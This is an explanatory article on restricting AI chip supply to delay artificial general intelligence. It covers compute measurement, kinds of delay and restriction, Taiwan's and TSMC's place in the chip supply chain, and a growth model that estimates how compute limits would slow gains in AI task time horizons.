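# Restricting AI chips to delay artificial general intelligence: the case, the costs and Taiwan's role

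## Chips, computing power and two kinds of delay

Restricting AI chips is one proposed way to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. The companies closest to building AGI depend on very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. Proponents argue that if governments restricted access to these chips, AI would improve more slowly, and people could use the added time to make it safe and prepare for its effects. The idea covers policies as different as the American controls on sales to China, which date from 2022, and a worldwide cap on production, which so far has only been proposed.

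### What the chips do

Current AI programs are neural networks, which run by doing an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another. An ordinary computer processor does its calculations largely in sequence, while an AI chip does a great many at once and saves circuitry by using less precise numbers. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 study from a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated that this makes AI chips tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed for drawing images on screens. CSET also estimated that doing the same work on older AI chips cost at least ten times as much, so a rule that covers only the newest chips can still hold back the developers it applies to.

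Compute, short for computing power, is measured in two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia lists its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, but that figure assumes that half the values in the network are zeros the chip can skip. Without skipping zeros, the rate is about 989 trillion FLOP/s. Real training runs reach only part of that rate, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for a chip closely related to the H100.

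Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that recurs in AI law, and suppose that the chips reach 30 percent of their ordinary rate. One H100 would need

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ seconds,

which is about 10,700 years. A hundred thousand of them would need 39 days, and ten thousand would need nearly thirteen months. The larger number is realistic: OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. So if a government takes away nine tenths of a developer's chips, the same job takes ten times as long, provided that nobody finds a way to get an equally good model from fewer operations. That proviso carries a lot of weight.

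The best-known use of compute is training, in which a developer runs a network over a vast body of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Before that final run, the developer also uses a great deal of compute on experiments that show which methods work, on producing artificial data, and on models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs behind released models. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. The final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

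Comparing AI models by their final training runs can give the opposite result from comparing the total compute used to develop them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes GPT-5 as having a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, though developing it probably took more compute in total. Anyone who looked only at final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

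Inference, the remaining use, means running the finished model to answer questions or do work. It uses about as many chips as everything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures fleets in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their speed, and estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference. The two overlap, because some training now involves having a model attempt a task many times and rewarding the good attempts, and each attempt is itself inference.

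### Delay of what?

The delay a restriction causes is the time between when an event would have happened without it and when the event happens with it. Anyone who claims a delay therefore has to specify the event, which is difficult for AGI. Fried reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a September 2026 press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". If he is right that AGI has arrived, chip policy can no longer delay it.

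Many people disagree. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that people would surely find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, and judged in 2026 that AI clearly did not yet meet that standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a different test, which is whether an AI can match the range and skill of a well-educated adult on the kinds of tests psychologists give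 people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems of 2024 and 2025 fell short of this second standard, partly because they were bad at storing long-term memories. A model could pass either test years before the other, and a chip limit might delay one date much more than the other.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. A laboratory might train a model that equals a skilled worker but lack the chips to run the millions of copies needed to transform an economy. A chip limit would then delay transformative AI but do little to delay AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. For people who mainly fear losing control of AI, the milestone to watch is probably superintelligence or some point shortly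 before it, and Brockman's announcement settles very little for them.

### Absolute and relative delay

Suppose that a leading country is on course to reach AGI in 2030 and its rival in 2032. The leader stops selling chips to the rival, whose date slips to 2035. The relative delay is three years, but the absolute delay is zero because the world still gets its first AGI in 2030. AGI might even arrive sooner if the leader's own companies buy the chips that the rival would have bought. Suppose instead that both countries accept a ceiling on chip production that delays each of them by two years. AGI then first arrives in 2032, an absolute delay of two years, and the rival is still two years behind.

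People who argue about chip policy often conflate the two kinds of delay, though their effects on risk can differ greatly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) offers a toy model of two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Carlsmith made these numbers up to illustrate the incentives, but under them a restriction that only decides who wins lowers the risk by ten percentage points, while one that slows both countries lowers it by at least forty.

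A relative delay can become an absolute one if the leader chooses to slow down. Carlsmith uses the term "burning a lead" for when a country or company that is far enough ahead slows down to spend the time on safety and still arrives first. In the example above, the leader could use its five-year lead to wait until 2033 or 2034. But the chip restriction does not force it to wait, and it can wait only as long as its lead lasts.

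### Three ways to restrict chips

The most familiar restriction is denial, in which a government keeps chips from a particular rival. American policy towards China is an example, and it mainly offers relative delay.

A supply limit is a worldwide restriction on how many chips companies make or how many anyone may hold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe two versions. Under a quota, regulators set how much AI compute manufacturers may produce each year. Under a "compute reserve", governments buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then resell them or rent them out at whatever pace they think safe. They might, for instance, fill half of each order from the past six months and hold the other half for at least six more. Chipmakers would still have a reason to build factories, so governments could speed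 up again later more easily than after years under a quota. Neither version affects chips already running, so AI would keep improving, but more slowly.

Limiting the supply of chips is the obvious way to achieve absolute delay, but it is a blunt one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. A cap on all chips would also restrict the rest, including the compute used by smaller developers and video recommendation systems.

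Under a use limit, companies keep their chips but the law restricts what they do with them. The simplest form is a cap on the FLOP in any one training run. But little of the research budget goes to final runs, so such a cap could leave most of the search for better methods untouched. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof would instead cap the compute that AI companies use for internal research, in order to slow that search, and regards six-month training pauses and bans on new data centres as worse tools. To enforce any use limit, an inspector must know what the chips are doing, and counting them does not reveal that. One partial answer, listed by Sastry and colleagues, is to restrict in hardware how chips connect to one another, so that their owners cannot easily join large numbers of them into a single training run.

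### Why chips and not data or ideas

AI developers need data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and skilled people as well as compute, and a government that wanted to slow them down could in principle go after any of these. Sastry and colleagues give the fullest case for choosing compute. They rate each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Supply in few hands |
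|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are the authors' own judgements, but they rest on fairly concrete reasons. A large AI data centre can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts, which makes it hard to hide, although an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial site. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it by unplugging a cable, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Chips can be counted, and their speeds are published. A handful of firms control the steps in making chips, so a government needs only a few companies to cooperate.

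Ideas are harder to restrict than chips. Once a researcher publishes a method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Finished models are also hard to restrict, since someone who steals one can run a copy on relatively few chips. This is an argument for acting early, because a chip limit is most effective while a developer is still building a model and much less effective after the model has spread.

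Even a hostile reader accepts the paper's central claim that hardware is by far the easiest thing to restrict. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, published in the newsletter From the New World, attacks the paper's proposals at length and calls the compute reserve nationalisation under another name. Yet its author considers a neutral compute cap the best compromise in theory, but doubts that real politics would deliver one.

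Controlling chips may not be enough, even though they are the easiest input to control. Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to restraint, stresses that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor or prevent, and that as algorithms improve, people can do more with any computing power the rules fail to control.

### How the idea developed

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with being among the first to draw attention, in 2018, to compute as a means of governing AI. By 2020 CSET was telling US policymakers that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for export controls and that chips were a better one. That argument was about national advantage, and so were the controls Washington imposed in October 2022, which were meant to hold back China, especially its military.

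A different group proposed slowing everyone. In December 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly refused even to consider slowing it down, and argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. One option it listed was reducing the compute available for AI, through rules on production and trade or through sellers' choices. Three months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

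President Biden also made compute a regulatory threshold in October 2023, when he signed an executive order, since revoked, requiring developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations. In their paper, published four months later, Sastry and colleagues treated both export controls and a deliberate slowing of the whole field as ways to use control over compute. They left open whether anyone should have the power to set the pace of an entire technology.

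Calls for pacing appeared in 2026. Pacing means slowing progress on the most capable models enough for safety work to keep up, without necessarily stopping it. In March 2026, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued for "building the brakes" before anyone is sure they are needed, and counted the narrow chip supply chain as a significant source of leverage.

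## Why most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and what that makes controllable

The chip supply chain is most concentrated in Taiwan, where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the leading AI chips for other companies. But TSMC needs Dutch machines, Korean and American memory, and its customers' designs, which come mostly from the United States. Several governments could therefore interrupt production, but to limit it for long, a government would need most of the others to agree.

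### The route of one chip

Nvidia designs its Rubin chips, which it began shipping in 2026, but owns no factory that could make them. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Google sold or deployed the second-largest number, mainly its TPUs for use in its own data centres. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei had smaller shares. The leading design software comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics. *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI* (Toews, 2023) counts all three as American, though Germany's Siemens owns Mentor.

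The design then goes to a chip factory, called a fab. Workers coat a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical. A machine projects part of the circuit pattern onto the coating, other machines etch it into the surface, and the process repeats for dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which weigh about 165 tons each. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes them. Japanese firms supply much of the light-sensitive chemical and many of the wafers.

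TSMC manufactures Nvidia's Rubin chip and almost every competing chip. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were moving their main AI chips to the same TSMC process, N3, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The 3 stands for "3-nanometre", which names a generation of technology and no longer describes the size of anything on the chip. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips made up roughly 6 percent of the 2025 total and come from a separate manufacturing chain because American controls restrict its access to TSMC.

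A fast processor sits idle much of the time unless its memory can keep up, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. HBM is the most expensive part of the finished product. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Epoch AI considers HBM perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. In December 2025, a Micron executive said the industry had not seen such a mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years.

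The memory makers ship their stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to TSMC, which mounts them beside the processor on a thin piece of silicon that connects the parts. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates from industry analysts' figures that TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes packaging as still one of three main bottlenecks after this nearly fivefold expansion, along with HBM and the wafers that carry the processors.

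Finally, other companies build the packaged chips into servers. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn do much of this work, in Taiwan and at plants abroad, so this step is easier to move than the others. It is still very important to Taiwan's economy. Data-processing machines, a trade category that includes servers, made up 33.5 percent of the island's exports in the first eight months of 2026, or about $192 billion, according to figures in Chatterjee's *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (2026).

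### Why fabrication ended up in Taiwan

Until the 1980s, chip companies generally made the chips they designed. Then the industry began to split into "fabless" companies, which only design chips, and foundries, which make other companies' designs. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 purely as a foundry. Because it sold no chips of its own, its customers did not have to worry about handing their designs to a competitor.

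From then on, TSMC's size helped it grow further. Toews reports that the company spent $20 billion on a single site, Fab 18, and in 2021 announced $100 billion of investment over three years. It could afford this because it spread the cost over more chips than anyone else made. The new factories kept TSMC ahead of its competitors, which attracted customers whose orders paid for the next factories.

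Higher volume also gives a foundry's engineers more practice at finding the causes of defects, which raises its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Toews cites estimates of up to 80 percent for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, against 10 to 20 percent for Samsung when it started 3-nanometre production in 2022. Samsung has had four years to improve, so the comparison is out of date, but it illustrates why buying the same machines is not enough to match TSMC.

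GlobalFoundries spent billions of dollars trying to match TSMC and still failed. AMD created the company in 2009 by spinning off its factories, with financing from an Abu Dhabi state fund. In 2018, GlobalFoundries' managers concluded that the company was too small to ever earn back its investment in each new generation of technology, and they stopped trying to make the most advanced chips.

TSMC has also spent decades working with its suppliers and customers, who fit their software, machines and designs to its standards. Chang called this network the "Grand Alliance" and said that TSMC and its ten biggest customers together spent more on research than Samsung and Intel combined. Many specialised suppliers and experienced engineers work near TSMC's plants on Taiwan's west coast, and the company has kept its core research team on the island.

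### How long a replacement would take

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, but Wei expected the spending to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The analyst Ben Thompson quotes these remarks in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

That timetable is for the company that already knows how to do it. A newcomer would also have to raise its yields, and its customers would have to spend years adapting their chip designs to the new process. An entirely new way of making chips would take even longer. *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper (Barnett, 2026), notes that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. These figures suggest that replacing even a modest part of TSMC's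 Taiwanese output would take at least about three years. Replacing most of it could easily take most of a decade.

TSMC is moving some production to Arizona. Its first plant there entered volume production in late 2024 and its second should open in late 2027, according to AiSeek's *台湾、先端技術サプライチェーン向けに最大40億ドルのテキサス産業拠点を準備* (2026), a Japanese-language news digest that puts TSMC's total pledge for Arizona at $265 billion. The second plant is behind schedule, as Toews wrote in 2023 that it would open in 2026. Toews also expected the two plants to process 600,000 wafers a year, less than 5 percent of TSMC's total, though that total includes many older and simpler chips.

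Customers of an Arizona fab still depend on Taiwan. In January 2026, the chips it produced still had to be sent across the Pacific for packaging and testing. In October 2026, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips were still packaged in Taiwan.

Besides TSMC, only Samsung and Intel are close to the leading edge. Thompson said Intel had not fully caught up with TSMC but was "at least in the ballpark", and he treated neither company as a workable alternative for the big AI chip designers at the start of 2026. Intel needs a large outside customer before its factories can pay for themselves, but customers have little reason to go first. The processor is a small part of the cost of a system, so a discount from Intel would not make up for a chip that arrived late or did not work.

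### What concentration makes possible

An inspector counting the world's new AI chips would have only a few factories to visit. Barnett concludes that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Outsiders can also get a rough count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips are sold from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press, and most of its 90 percent ranges span about a factor of two. Epoch AI has also used customs records to track where the chips go, which works well because so much packaging happens in one place.

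Inspectors inside the factories could do much better, because they could compare the records of different companies. If TSMC reports packaging 10 million chips with eight stacks of memory each, the memory makers should have shipped at least 80 million stacks, and the number of processor wafers should match too. A company that wanted to hide chips would need false records at several firms in at least two countries. This difficulty is probably the best argument for controlling AI through chips.

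Concentration also lets several governments restrict the supply of AI chips, though their restrictions would take effect at different speeds. If Taiwan stopped exporting finished chips, buyers would notice within weeks. If South Korea withheld memory, packaging lines would stop once their stocks ran out. If the Netherlands withheld new EUV machines, existing fabs would keep running, and buyers would notice the shortage two or three years later, when the next fabs failed to open. Withdrawing ASML's maintenance engineers would disrupt production sooner.

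### A brake that TSMC applied by accident

Thompson argues that TSMC has already slowed the AI industry through ordinary business caution. The company raised its investment sharply in 2021, kept it roughly flat afterwards and cut it slightly in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release, when the companies buying its customers' chips were starting to spend heavily on AI. It raised investment again only in 2025, by 37 percent to $41 billion. By then Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were telling investors that they could use more computing capacity than they had.

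Electricity is also often blamed for the shortage. Wei asked the companies building the data centres about this, and they said they had planned their power supply years earlier and that the bottleneck was chips from TSMC.

Thompson considers TSMC's caution rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come before it sells a chip, so an empty fab loses a great deal of money, and Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. But this caution leaves TSMC's customers at risk of having too few chips and losing sales. Thompson thinks only a competitor that could take TSMC's business would change that, and that begging TSMC to expand will not.

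TSMC chose not to build some factories in 2023, which left fewer chips for sale in 2025 and 2026. If a government restricted new factories, supply would probably take about as long to fall, whereas a quota on finished chips would take effect almost at once.

The episode is weaker evidence that a limit would delay AGI. Epoch AI suspects that memory was the tightest constraint in late 2025. If so, a memory shortage might soon have limited chip production even if TSMC had expanded more aggressively. The slowdown was also mild. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of computing power had still tripled during 2025. A policy meant to delay AGI by years would have to restrict supply much more.

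Thompson's remedy also conflicts with the aims of people who want a limit. If Samsung or Intel became a real competitor, the world would have more chips and inspectors would have more companies to watch. This is one reason Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated.

### Whose consent a limit needs

Taiwan's government has been reluctant to restrict its most successful industry. In June 2026 it was considering curbs on AI chip sales to China to bring its rules closer to American ones, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026). Its leaders had already expressed discomfort about restricting the companies that had made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world. Unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not then a crime under Taiwanese law. This reluctance concerned sales to China, which claims Taiwan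 as its own territory. A worldwide cap would go much further, because it would also restrict sales to Taiwan's best customers and its main protector.

The United States has a good deal of influence over the Taiwanese government's choice, because American rules can apply to foreign factories that use American software or equipment, and because most of the final buyers are American. But other governments have a say over inputs the United States cannot supply: the Netherlands over EUV machines, South Korea over most of the memory, and Japan over chemicals, wafers and some of the other equipment.

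Any one of these governments could probably interrupt production for a while. Holding it at a chosen level for years is much harder, because governments that disagreed with the limit would pay for replacements, as Washington and Taipei are already doing for other reasons. One government's refusal would therefore remain effective for roughly as long as a replacement takes. Three years might be enough for a short pause, but a decade-long limit would need nearly everyone in the chain to agree. So far these governments have cooperated mainly on keeping technology from China, which burdens their own companies far less than such a limit would.

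### The chips already sold

Controlling chip factories does not give control over the chips that have already left them. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, if installation takes three months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million. The unit compares chips by their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s. It ignores differences in memory and networking, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can perform quite differently.

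The stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million that year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. There are some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the release of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, buyers would add roughly 33 million, bringing the stock to about 53 million by the end of the year.

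Other figures fit this reasonably well. Liang (2026) reported that in July more than 60 very large data centres represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of 44 million, which is probably too high for July because some of the sites were still under construction. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone.

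Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of this computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new capacity reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, as 何 reports, but many of them are slower models.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone had about a quarter. These companies rent much of their capacity to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's estimates of what the leading developers were using in December 2025 have wide margins:

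| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

So the US government has the most power over existing chips. A rule on how five American companies use their computers would cover most of the world's stock without involving Taiwan. Coverage would be incomplete, since some of those companies' data centres are abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves out smuggled chips, which by a separate estimate totalled between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in China by the end of 2025.

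Rapid growth makes the unrecorded chips a smaller share of the total. If governments had registered every new AI chip from January 2026, then on the projection above, about 60 percent of the world's AI compute would be registered by the end of the year. But Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters as well as the share. One percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold before 2026 is 200,000, and Barnett estimates that training a leading model requires 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. Whoever held that one percent would still have to gather the chips in one place or learn to train across several sites.

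Old chips would remain useful for years. For Nvidia's main AI chips since the V100, the median gap between a chip's release and the last leading model trained on it was 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. If that pattern holds, developers would still be training leading models on Rubin chips in about 2030. They stopped using earlier chips mainly because newer ones did more work for the same money and electricity, so a limit on new chips would remove much of the reason to replace old ones.

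## How much fewer chips would slow AI progress

If a developer's computing power grew half as fast, its AI would also improve about half as fast, according to a short mathematical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). This rule gives an estimate of how long a chip limit would delay a given level of ability. But it depends on several assumptions, and AI has since improved faster than growth in computing power seems to explain.

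### What a time horizon measures

The model measures AI ability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the AI's success rate from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent.

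A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AIs usually finish several times faster. An AI with that horizon has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

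From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, which is a bit more than threefold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that it was now doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

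### From computing power to longer tasks

The model starts with the equation

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon and C is the compute that goes into training, in FLOP. A is the efficiency of the algorithms: if researchers find a way to get the same result from half the operations, A doubles. F is whatever function turns the product A × C, known as effective compute, into a time horizon.

A second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues borrow from the economics of growth, describes how algorithms improve:

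dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which A rises over time, t. E is experimental compute, the FLOP a developer spends on testing ideas. The exponent λ reflects how much running more experiments helps, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and k is a constant. Both exponents are positive.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is k × E^λ ÷ A^β. If E stays the same, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls because A is also in the denominator. To keep A growing at a steady rate, a developer must increase E fast enough for E^λ to keep up with A^β. Writing g for a growth rate (strictly, the yearly change in the natural logarithm), that condition is

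g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Compute has grown so quickly that algorithms should approach this steady rate within months.

Differentiating the first equation gives the growth of the time horizon:

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)]

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent and the algorithms stay the same. Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so that C and E both grow as fast as the total, E + C. Then

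g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(E + C)

If γ is constant, the coefficient of g(E + C) is a fixed number, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's growth rate. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that γ is constant.

They put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The exponent, γ(1 + λ/β), is then about 0.89, so ten times as much research compute goes with a horizon nearly eight times as long. The 1 represents the effect of bigger training runs, and λ/β represents the effect of better algorithms that come from more experiments. On these figures, almost half of compute's effect comes through experiments. A legal cap that stopped training runs from growing but did not limit experiments would therefore slow the growth of the horizon by only about half.

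### A test on two families of models

If γ is constant, models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

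Whitfill and colleagues allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. A single slope then explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation in the 30 data points (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the biggest ones with too little data for their size. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training error, and R² rose to 0.949.

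The data cover a roughly ten-thousandfold range of compute, which is encouraging. But two families are a small sample, and a straight line would also fit other theories. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

### Their forecasts

The slowdown scenario follows OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028, and then extends the 2029–2030 growth rate into later years. In this scenario, OpenAI's AI would complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80 percent reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend alone suggests. In the model, a chip limit that held OpenAI to the same amounts of compute would cause the same delays.

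Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The delays also grow if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, because a developer then needs more doublings of compute to reach a given milestone. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening, the projected delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

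METR's new figures have made the dates in these forecasts outdated. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours, or one working month, around September 2027. That is well before even the 2029 date, which assumed no slowdown.

### Slower growth compared with a one-off loss

To reach a target of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the horizon has to grow 74-fold from 27 hours, which takes about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes 22 months, until autumn 2028. If compute growth halves and the doubling time rises to 7.2 months, it takes 45 months, until summer 2030.

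Halving the growth in compute is a drastic measure. A developer whose compute would have quadrupled each year can only double it, so after two years it has a quarter of the compute it would have had. The developer still needs about 13 times its present compute for the horizon to reach 2,000 hours, and the limit only delays when it gets that much.

For other cases, the delay is

n × T × (1/s − 1)

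where n is the number of doublings still needed, T is the present doubling time and s is the share of compute growth that remains. A milder limit that left three quarters of the growth would delay the 2,000-hour horizon by about seven and a half months. The formula breaks down if compute stops growing altogether. It then gives an infinite delay, but in the second equation above, a developer with a fixed stock of chips still finds better algorithms, only at a falling rate.

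A one-off loss has a different effect. Suppose that a developer loses half its chips and its compute then goes on growing fourfold a year. Six months later it has as much compute as before the loss, and from then on it stays six months behind its old path. In general the delay in years is

ln(1/r) ÷ ln(G)

where r is the fraction of compute that survives and G is the factor by which compute grows each year. Losing nine tenths would cost about 20 months. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, losing half would cost nine months, because the developer would need longer to replace it.

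About three months of the six-month delay would appear at first, based on the estimate of λ/β for OpenAI, because researchers would still know their existing methods and only training would be affected. The other three months would build up as the developer ran fewer experiments than it otherwise would have.

| Time horizon | Arrival on trend | Arrival if compute growth halves | Delay from halved growth | Delay from losing half the compute once |
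|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 9 months | 19 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 22 months | 45 months | 22 months | 6 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 34 months | 69 months | 34 months | 6 months |

A government that confiscated half of a developer's chips and then let it buy freely would delay the developer by about six months, however far away AGI was. For a delay of several years, the government would have to limit the growth of the developer's chip supply over a period of years.

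### From the world's chips to a laboratory's research

The model describes a developer's research compute, which need not shrink in proportion to the world's supply of chips. The leading developers probably hold less than half of the world's compute, so if supply tightened they could outbid other users. Doubling their share would make up for about six months of fourfold annual growth. OpenAI could roughly double its research compute again by moving chips from inference to research, though it would lose the revenue from its users.

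These reserves could delay the effect of a worldwide supply limit on the leading laboratories by up to a year. That delay would matter little if the limit lasted a decade, but it could cancel most of the effect of a short limit. A rule that directly limited each laboratory's research compute would avoid the problem.

### Researchers as well as chips

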